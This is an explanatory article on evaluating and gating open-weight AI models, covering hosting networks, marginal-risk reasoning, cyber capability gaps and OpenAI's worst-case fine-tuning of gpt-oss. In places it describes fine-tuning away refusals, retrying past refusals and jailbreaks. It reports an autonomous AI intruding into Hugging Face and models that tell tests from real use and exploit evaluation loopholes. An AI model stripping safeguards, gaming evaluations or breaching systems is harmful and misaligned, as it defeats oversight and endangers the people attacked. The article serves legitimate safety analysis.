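# Safety evaluation and gating of open-weight AI models run by independent operators

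## Open-weight models and the people who run them

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, the public can download. Examples include DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can run a downloaded model on their own hardware, alter it and pass it on, and the developer has no technical way to stop them. Safety evaluation of such a model means testing what it can do, including after someone has altered it. Gating means setting conditions that a model must meet before a developer releases it or a host offers it to others. A company that keeps a model on its own servers is responsible for both. Once the weights are public, much of that responsibility passes to the operators, meaning everyone other than the developer who runs a copy. Operators differ a good deal in what they control and what they can see.

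### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a piece of text. The developer trains the model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters, and its training took 2.1 million hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, which is equivalent to about 240 years on a single H100.

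OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a 60.8 GiB file, which fits on an ordinary external drive. OpenAI kept it that small by quantizing most of the weights to 4.25 bits each. The model runs on one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB.

Running a model is called inference. A program loads the weights, reads the user's text, then repeatedly computes the next token and adds it to the text. Free programs such as Ollama and vLLM do this, and operators can use them without contacting the model's developer.

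Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the model's weights. It takes a tiny fraction of the resources used in the original training. OpenAI states on the repository page for *gpt-oss-120b* that the model can be fine-tuned on a single H100 server. The result is a derivative, or modified copy. People also make derivatives by merging two sets of weights or compressing one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that fine-tuning can also erode a model's safety training by accident, even when the datasets are common and harmless. An operator who runs "a version of gpt-oss-120b"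 may therefore be running a model that OpenAI never tested.

Some safeguards are in the weights, chiefly the model's tendency to refuse certain requests, which OpenAI instilled during training. Others are outside the model: input and output filters, identity checks on customers, and people who look for patterns of abuse. A download includes only the safeguards in the weights. A developer can publish filters alongside the model, but Casper and colleagues note that a user who has the weights can trivially disable those filters. OpenAI titled its document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems and make their own decisions about keeping them safe.

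### Open weights, open source and API access

People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Tse and colleagues reserve "open-weight" for releases that leave out the training data and the training pipeline, which covers most of the well-known models. They treat openness as a spectrum, in line with the definitions of the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation. gpt-oss-120b sits somewhere in the middle. Its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use, modification and redistribution, and OpenAI's accompanying usage policy is a 201-byte file whose only concrete requirement is that users obey applicable law. OpenAI describes the training data only in outline. Without the data, outsiders cannot repeat the training or check what the company filtered out, but they can still run and alter the model. The release of the weights is therefore what matters for hosting and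 misuse.

With access through an API (application programming interface), by contrast, the weights stay on the provider's servers. Customers send and receive text, and the provider can log requests, close accounts and replace the model overnight. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside evaluators found an updated version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which the company cannot roll back in the same way.

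The two categories overlap in practice because many people also use open-weight models through an API, which is run by a hosting company. OpenAI does not offer its gpt-oss models in its own API or in ChatGPT, so any API for them is run by someone else.

### Four kinds of operator

| Operator | What they control | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| A person on their own machine | The version of the model, its settings, any filters | Their own use, which nobody else sees |
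| A commercial host | Which models it offers, its filters, its customers' accounts | Customers' requests and payment details, as far as it keeps them |
| A member of a permissionless network | Their own hardware, and which of the network's models to run on it | Workload and earnings; the text itself only if the network's design exposes it |
| A company running a model internally | The model, its filters, which staff have access | Its employees' use |

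A single setting can turn a private user into a host. TechInformed explains that Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on unless the owner changes the address it listens to. Many owners have changed it. *Silent Brothers*, an investigation by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning firm Censys, found about 175,000 publicly reachable Ollama machines in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. About 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity, and the owners of nearly half the machines had set up the model to call tools, for instance to execute code. These owners are hosts because strangers can use their models, though some may not know it.

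Commercial hosting may involve several companies. According to Microsoft's catalogue page *OpenAI gpt-oss-120b*, Fireworks runs the model, and data passes between the two companies. Either could in principle notice abuse.

Companies that run a model internally do so largely because outsiders can't see how they use it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) names AI Sweden, Orange and Snowflake as early partners with whom the company studied such uses, from hosting models on a firm's own premises for data security to fine-tuning them on specialised data. Such firms can add their own controls, including gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI that sort text according to a policy the operator writes. But OpenAI receives none of the data that people send to models they host themselves. Its web form for reporting harmful content depends on somebody finding the content and tracing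 it to gpt-oss.

### How a permissionless network works

A permissionless network is a hosting network that any operator can join without approval from a central body. Chutes, for example, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network divided into "subnets" that each pay participants in tokens for one kind of work.

People who supply hardware to Chutes are called miners. The requirements for joining are technical: servers with fixed internet addresses, at least as much RAM as GPU memory, and a registered cryptographic key. The GPUs can be anything from cheap older cards to machines with eight H100s. A program called Gepetto on each miner's system selects which "chutes" to run. A chute is a packaged application, often a model with the code to serve it. Chutes supplies a default version of Gepetto and urges miners to rewrite it to earn more.

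Customers send requests to one web address that Chutes operates, never directly to a miner. Validators hand out the work to miners and grade it. According to Taostats' *Miner (Architecture)*, a guide to Bittensor, every request to a miner passes through a validator, since only validators can award a score and a miner has no reason to serve anyone else. *Why Chutes?*, from the trade publication TAO Daily, describes one main validator on Chutes, run by Rayon Labs, that assigns the workloads, while other validators audit by checking the logs and recomputing the payouts. Chutes says running a validator is complex and expensive, and hopes that most will delegate the job.

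Checking starts with the hardware. To stop miners from passing off cheap cards as expensive ones, a tool called GraVal makes each GPU perform matrix multiplications seeded with details of the device, with 95% of its memory available for the task. Verifying which model the GPU is running is harder, and a later section covers it.

Pay follows a score over seven days. Chutes' *Scoring Metrics and Weights* gives the formula:

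score = 0.55 × compute + 0.25 × completed jobs + 0.15 × variety + 0.05 × bounties

Each term is the miner's share of the network's total. Variety measures how many different chutes the miner runs at once, weighted by the GPUs each chute needs and adjusted to favour miners above the median. Bounties go to the first miner to get an application running. Suppose a miner supplies 2% of the compute, completes 1% of the jobs, has 3% of the variety score and wins no bounties. Their score is 1.10 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 1.8% of the total. Chutes excludes failed jobs and jobs reported for issues. Otherwise, the score does not depend on whether a model is safe to serve, and a miner who declines a popular model gives up income.

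Customers pay by bank card or in tokens. Miners receive Chutes' own token, and customer payments cover only part of what is issued to them. TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes' Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens* reports that the platform is now trying to close the gap between its revenue and what it issues to miners.

So "permissionless" applies to the supply of hardware. The web address, the catalogue, the card payments and the main validator each belong to one identifiable party. Anyone who wanted a network like this to reject a model would start with those parties.

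### gpt-oss-120b from upload to use

OpenAI uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, on 5 August 2025. It could have withheld them until that day, and it decided to release them after testing versions that its own staff had fine-tuned for harm (covered in the section on worst-case testing). Hugging Face could have declined to store the files and could still delete them, but deletion would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. Downloads from Hugging Face had passed 3 million a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote, and neither company can observe what people do with the weights after downloading them.

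Commercial hosts came next. Before launch, OpenAI had arranged for Azure, AWS, Fireworks, Together AI and others to host gpt-oss-120b. Any of them could have refused, and each can stop hosting it at any time. Doubleword, a smaller host, shut the model down on 30 October 2026 and pointed customers to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Google's Gemma 4, according to its page *GPT OSS 120B*. Customers who preferred the original could use another host. OpenRouter, a business that forwards requests to hosts, lists 20 providers on its page *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b*. When one host returns an error, OpenRouter tries the next.

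That means a single host's withdrawal barely affects the customer. It also puts the router in a stronger position than any one host. OpenRouter already enforces other kinds of conditions. For example, a business customer can have its requests confined to Europe, and a request fails if no European host is available. A host that keeps logs can use them to detect misuse only in its own share of the traffic.

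Operators of network nodes can see even less. TypingMind's *gpt oss 120b TEE* shows Chutes offering the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. Chutes tells customers that even its own operators cannot see their prompts. This benefits anyone with confidential data, but it also means that neither the miner nor the platform can recognise a dangerous request from its text. They are left with account data showing who paid, how much they used and when. Chutes can remove the model from its catalogue, but a miner can only decline to run it, and another miner may then take the work.

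The model ends up on a private machine, whose owner downloads it with one typed command and starts it with another. After that, only the owner can refuse a request, delete the model or know what it is doing. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, calls such models "invisible to regulators".

### Publishing, listing and serving

Arguments about whether a model "should be available" tend to conflate three decisions. Publishing a model means putting its weights where the public can download them. Listing it means adding it to a catalogue that users can choose from. Serving it means loading the weights on a machine and using them to answer requests.

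A commercial host both lists and serves its models, so the difference between listing and serving is easy to miss. On Chutes, staff or customers list models, while miners decide which ones to serve. In *Chutes*, the platform's own introduction, Agar promises new models "minutes after release" and invites customers to add any that are missing. A model can therefore be in the catalogue with no machine running it. An exposed Ollama machine, by contrast, serves a model that no catalogue lists. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b but has never served it through its own API.

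Unlike the other two, publishing is irreversible, because each download is a complete, working copy that does not depend on the original. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there is no way to roll back all existing copies or ensure they all receive a safety update, so a corrected version helps only operators who choose to install it.

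People can get a model through a host only while that host keeps listing or serving it. Casper and colleagues grant that an end to service can make a model much less accessible. How much less depends mostly on the model's size. If every host dropped gpt-oss-20b, anyone with a copy and 16 GB of memory could still run it. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve or fine-tune, which is why Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Most other people can reach a model of that size only through a host, so a host's refusal may leave them without access.

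## Marginal risk and the threshold for open release

A developer gets one chance to decide on an open release. A common way to decide is to compare the harm people are likely to do with the release against the harm they would do without it. The difference is the release's marginal risk, and the usual argument for publishing builds on it:

1. Only the risk that a release adds should count against it.
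2. People can already get a comparable capability elsewhere.
3. So this release adds little risk, and the developer may go ahead.

OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning for gpt-oss. Uren (2026), in a Lawfare cybersecurity newsletter, applied the premise about availability to hacking. He wrote that open-weight models had caught up with frontier models, and that this made the debate over Anthropic's closed model Mythos moot.

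### Where the argument comes from

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others that recommended judging open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this advice into a six-step method. An analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, estimates the risk without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions.

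Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software flaws. Attackers had long automated that search with free tools such as Metasploit and "fuzzers", which feed a program odd inputs until it fails. Defenders use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. They rated the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop and face-swapping apps could already produce such images, but people could fine-tune open image models on a particular victim, and a non-expert could then run the result on a laptop. Several incidents had already caused clear harm.

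Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that those studies did not demonstrate an increase in risk, which is weaker than showing there was none. In *Public Safety*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It called the added cyber risk unclear and warned that future models might differ. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, the NTIA report recommended against restricting open weights but kept the option of doing so later.

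These judgements are less reliable now, especially on cyber. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before the fixes reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per exploit. These exploits were produced in research rather than by criminals, and writing an exploit for a published fix is a different task from finding a new flaw. Even so, the "low" rating from 2024 can't be relied on today unless the analysis is repeated.

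### Counting only added risk

The principle is hard to fault, because blocking a release prevents nothing if people would do the same harm without it. Deciding when to measure the added risk is harder, because the alternatives change while the released model remains available. Suppose a new open model gives attackers the same help as a closed one, whose provider blocks that use three months later. The open release adds no risk at first, but it adds a good deal once the block is in place.

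The open model may also become more dangerous after release, so a comparison made on release day is incomplete. Tse and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical once someone has jailbroken it (tricked it into answering requests it should refuse).

Even a reliable estimate of added risk would not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and can't account for risks nobody has thought of yet.

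### How far open models trail closed ones

Tests can partly establish whether people can already get a "comparable capability". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models against older closed models on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

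The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The higher figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected real network. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

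In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models in general capability by an average of four months since January. Its index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To measure the gap in time, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, since an open model counts as caught up if it wins just 5% of the resampled comparisons. If its estimated score must be higher, the gap grows to six months.

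Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Closed labs also don't always release their best models. These measurements show no clear trend. AISI saw the cyber gap narrow, whereas Epoch's general gap had been three months up to October 2025. GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on Epoch's newer cyber index, from October 2026.

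Other testers disagree about GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it on par with leading US models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models", though probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released. The firms tested investigation and the discovery of flaws. AISI also tested whether the model could complete an attack, and GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI's test is a better measure of what an attacker gains.

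A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. In June, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks, but the February models it matched came before those jumps. Uren's claim that open models had closed the gap was therefore too strong. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test in July, also places Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models.

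### Choosing the baseline

A small capability gap between open and closed models can be used to argue for or against open release. Closed models can already do what the open model does, so releasing it may seem to add little risk. But the release also makes near-frontier capability available without a closed provider's safeguards. AISI takes this second view and treats the gap as the time defenders have to prepare. GLM-5.2 shows how much the conclusion depends on what the open model is compared with.

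| Compared with | What GLM-5.2 added for attackers in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Web search and older hacking tools | A lot: it can work through part of a network attack by itself |
| Other open-weight models | Something: it was probably the most capable on cyber so far |
| Closed models, ignoring their safeguards | No new capability, but a lower price |
| Closed models with working safeguards | Whatever help those safeguards would have blocked |

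Uplift trials usually compare AI with web search. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for AISI in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half with AI tools and half without. Such a trial can measure how much AI helps low-skilled attackers, but not how much one more open model helps people who already have several.

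How much risk an open model adds over a closed one depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If a closed model blocks nine in ten malicious requests, an open model of equal ability that answers them all gives attackers ten times as much help. If the closed model blocks only one in ten, the open model gives about 11% more. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people can break the safeguards on an API too. NTIA listed the difference between jailbreaking a closed model and modifying an open one as a matter for further research. More is known about modifying open models. According to NTIA, removing the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B cost less than $200. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's short tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

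Price matters even where capability is equal. Across the short tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the same budget pays for about 45 times as many tasks with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Of the four comparisons, the comparison with other open models gives the smallest risk estimate that still reflects what attackers can download. Each release also raises this baseline for the next.

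### Small additions that compound

Tse and colleagues, citing the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that small increases in risk can compound across releases even if each release looks acceptable. A simple calculation shows how. Set the risk before the first release at 100, and let each of ten releases add 5% to the risk left by the last:

100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163

Suppose ten developers each release a model in turn, and each model raises risk by 5% over the one before. If every developer reports that increase accurately, all ten models would pass a rule that allows up to 10% per release, but together they would raise risk by 63%. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure.

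Improving defences may offset some of the risk that accumulates over successive releases. The fifth step of Kapoor and colleagues' framework requires the analyst to anticipate how defenders will respond. If each release adds 5% to the risk and better defences then remove 3%, each round multiplies the total by 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185, and ten rounds raise it by 20%. To cancel the increase, defenders would have to remove almost 4.8% each time. Whether they can do so depends on how fast they work, and a shorter gap between closed and open models leaves them less time.

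Another reply is that it would be odd to blame the tenth developer for the full 63-point increase. The first nine releases had already raised the total by 55 points, to 155, so holding back would prevent only the last 8. It might not prevent even those if a competitor published a similar model the following week.

A fixed baseline would measure every release against the same starting point, such as the risk on a chosen date. With a limit of 20% above that point, the first three releases in the example would pass, bringing the total to 116, and the fourth would fail because it would raise the total to 122. This approach would account for accumulated risk, but it would also make one developer's permission depend on what others had published, so developers would need a shared limit and someone to track the total. If one developer ignored the limit, refusing the others would prevent less harm.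 The moving baseline is still the right way to estimate what a single refusal would achieve, but it can't show how much risk a society has accepted in total.

Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has shifted the appropriate threshold. But they also base the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the closed frontier: the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for models that exceed it, standard evaluations for those level with it, and lighter checks for those well below it. As the frontier advances, a model of unchanged ability moves into the lighter category, though an attacker can do just as much with it. The framework's "red lines", the outcomes Tse and colleagues consider unacceptable, provide a more fixed limit.

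### Setting a threshold on four dimensions

Tse and colleagues wrote the framework for the AI safety and governance organisation Concordia AI and for Z.ai, which makes the GLM models and so has a commercial interest in where the threshold sits. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones (see the section on staged release) and bases the threshold on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | What open weights change |
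|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | The settings in which people use the model, with their rules and oversight | Use spreads to any setting, with no central oversight |
| Threat source | The people, accidents or model faults that could lead to harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a particular harm possible | A well-resourced team can raise them by fine-tuning |
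| Societal resilience | How well a society withstands harm and recovers from it | Defenders can adapt and run the model too |

In Tse and colleagues' framework, a model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb. The deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability together determine the risk, and societal resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each dimension, and they give no numbers, so two careful evaluators could follow the framework and disagree about the same model.

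One classification has four levels of attacker, from ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run, so a developer can't assume that a difficult modification will stay confined to the few people able to make it.

This is the main reason for a lower threshold. Suppose a lab will deploy a closed model only if it scores below 70 on a test of hacking ability with its safeguards on. The closed model scores 50, and the lab can monitor its use and withdraw it. An open model scores 50 as released, but a skilled team can fine-tune it to 75 and share the copy. If both labs look only at the released version, the open model needs a limit well below 70 to give the same protection. (The scores are invented.)

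An evaluator who has already fine-tuned the open model and measured the 75 should not also lower the threshold to allow for fine-tuning, because that would count the same risk twice. Some reduction still makes sense, because the developer can't monitor users or withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues also allow for a higher threshold, since outside users may find and fix problems, and better defences could justify raising it over time.

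Resilience is the hardest dimension to apply. Tse and colleagues give the example of mandatory checks on DNA orders, which make it harder to turn a model's biological knowledge into a pathogen. They note that the same model can fall above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it. But a public download reaches every country, so a developer that considers only its home country's defences will set the threshold too high for places with weaker ones.

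### Weighing the benefits on the same scale

If evaluators count only the risk that a release adds, they should also count only the benefit it adds. Earlier open models already provide much of what people value about openness, so a new one adds only its improvement over them. The value of that improvement varies with the kind of benefit.

The privacy benefit of open models often depends little on having the newest one. A clinic that must keep patient records on its own machines can use an existing open model, and gains from a new release only where the existing one isn't good enough.

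Outside researchers can study some general questions using older weights, but they need access to a new model to check its developer's claims about its internals. NTIA considers weights necessary for most useful testing, though not sufficient for the most exhaustive kind. Open weights also let researchers repeat an experiment after a closed provider would have retired the model, and some of AISI's safety research depends on open weights. Without the training data, however, researchers can't trace a model's biases to their source.

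Open weights also disperse power, because the developer is no longer the only one who decides what a model will refuse. Kapoor and colleagues expect this to help competition among the businesses that build on models, but not in the concentrated markets for chips and computing. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so the US should fund safer ones instead of leaving the field to China. Like the marginal-risk argument, his case depends on others publishing anyway. His proposal works only if people switch to the safer models, which attackers have little reason to do.

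The best-known recent example comes from defence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion, detected in July 2026, in which an autonomous AI system entered the company's systems through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several clusters over a weekend. The attacker's log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face first sent the evidence to closed models through commercial APIs, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) names the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and the credentials in the log never left the company.

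The attacker was a set of closed models. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own models were involved, during an internal evaluation. The incident is therefore not evidence that open weights help attackers, but it is some evidence that safeguards on closed models have an effect. If Opus and Fable refused to help a breach victim with genuine logs, they presumably refuse some attackers too, so a closed model's capability isn't simply "available" to everyone. However, attackers may lie or use jailbreaks, which a company's security team won't do. Hugging Face noted that no usage policy had bound its attacker, but said that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

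OpenMined, a non-profit, proposes that providers verify where such logs come from and make exceptions for defenders. It is promoting its own technology, but it is still true that if defenders had reliable access to closed models, an open release would add less to defence. Hugging Face would still have had a reason to keep the credentials in-house. Because GLM-5.2 was already public, another open model of the same ability would have added little to Hugging Face's response.

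People disagree about how far the case generalises. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face could run a large model on its own hardware and had staff who knew how to use it. A hospital would need both before the same model could help it.

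## Testing what a model can do once its safeguards are gone

Testing an open-weight model as its developer released it gives only a lower bound on what the weights can do, since anyone who downloads them can remove the model's refusals. One of OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss-120b, called Gryphon Free Response, requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to search the web, and that copy scored above the 20% that the company uses as an approximate score for human experts.

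### Lower bounds and worst cases

The published model may score low for reasons other than refusal. The testers may have given it no tools, or set it tasks that it could do only after a little more training. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a low score may not carry over to real use.

A worst-case evaluation tests what a capable adversary could get from the weights after altering them. Let S(m) be the score of model m on a test of some dangerous ability, and let w be the published model. An attacker with budget B can turn w into many different copies, and the worst case is the highest score among them:

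W(B) = the largest S(m) over all copies m that cost at most B to make

The published model's score, S(w), is a lower bound on W(B) because leaving the model unchanged uses none of the budget B.

Evaluators estimate W(B) by altering the model as an attacker would. They can try only some of the possible alterations, so strictly speaking their result is a lower bound too, though a higher one. Tse and colleagues describe such simulations as giving "tighter upper bounds", but this is true only if the evaluators are at least as skilled and well funded as the attackers they have in mind. A worst-case result is therefore hard to use unless the evaluators also state the budget they assumed.

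### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI ran such an evaluation before it released gpt-oss. OpenAI assumed an adversary who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on GPU time, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Its staff took the role of this adversary and trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with the company's own system for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful outputs.

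The OpenAI team first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell close to 0%, and it kept its score on a general science benchmark. The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. OpenAI also tracks a third risk, AI that speeds up AI research, but the team did no special training for it because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and a little more training would not change that.

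For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to use a web browser as it worked and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice has.

They compared the result with o3, using a version that doesn't refuse, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

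| Biology test | What it asks | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a laboratory protocol | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the open models |
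| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in protocols that are not online | 80th percentile of 12 PhD biologists | Below o3, clearly above the open models |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests with OpenAI. Across these, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

The comparison with other open models is uneven because only gpt-oss got the extra training. The others would presumably have scored higher with the same training, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds to what they can already do. In the fairest comparison, without browsing, at least one open-weight rival scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Both points support OpenAI's case on marginal risk, but the uneven training also means that nobody measured the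 worst case for the other three models, which were already public.

For hacking, the team used "capture the flag" challenges, where the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 of these and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They also built five simulated networks that required the model to chain several steps together.

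The training barely helped. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Browsing didn't help much. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and what it found helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

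An attacker can also keep trying. To estimate how much that would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of challenges the model solves within k attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If p is 0.2 and attempts are independent (α = 1), the share reaches 75% after seven attempts. With α = 0.5, it takes 39. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts. That many attempts would probably deter someone who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system, but it matters much less to a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines.

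OpenAI rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company had already judged o3 to be below that level, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was on average no better than o3. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings "contributed to" the decision to release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* goes further in its abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, concluding that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The tests alone cannot support that conclusion, because most of them were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack and none measured harm.

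### What a richer attacker or a later tool could change

METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counts eight, plus one partly addressed. OpenAI would consider only changes its staff could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, it made one material cut, removing a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, and it states that its conclusions did not change.

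OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for "High". It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, so a model that performs about as well as o3 may also be close, but outsiders can't tell how close.

The most informative biology test is ProtocolQA. It was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI had used for o3 on which o3 fell short of the experts, so METR pressed for more work on it. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated scores, reran all the models and added training data closer to the task. The fine-tuned gpt-oss still didn't reach the expert baseline, which makes the biology result more convincing, at least for this model and this budget.

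The study is much weaker evidence about attackers with more money. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that, perhaps with no intent to harm, does major retraining and then releases the weights for others to build on. OpenAI's threat model excluded that case. Wallace and colleagues also did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, and they acknowledge that doing so might have raised the scores further.

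The hacking result is the one most likely to go out of date. Most of the failures the team observed had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches too early. Better software around the model could correct some of these faults without changing the weights. Earlier research had already shown gains from programs that track progress and divide the work among several AI agents, but OpenAI used a simple set-up with a browser and a terminal. The training data also lacked examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, though it covered cryptography well.

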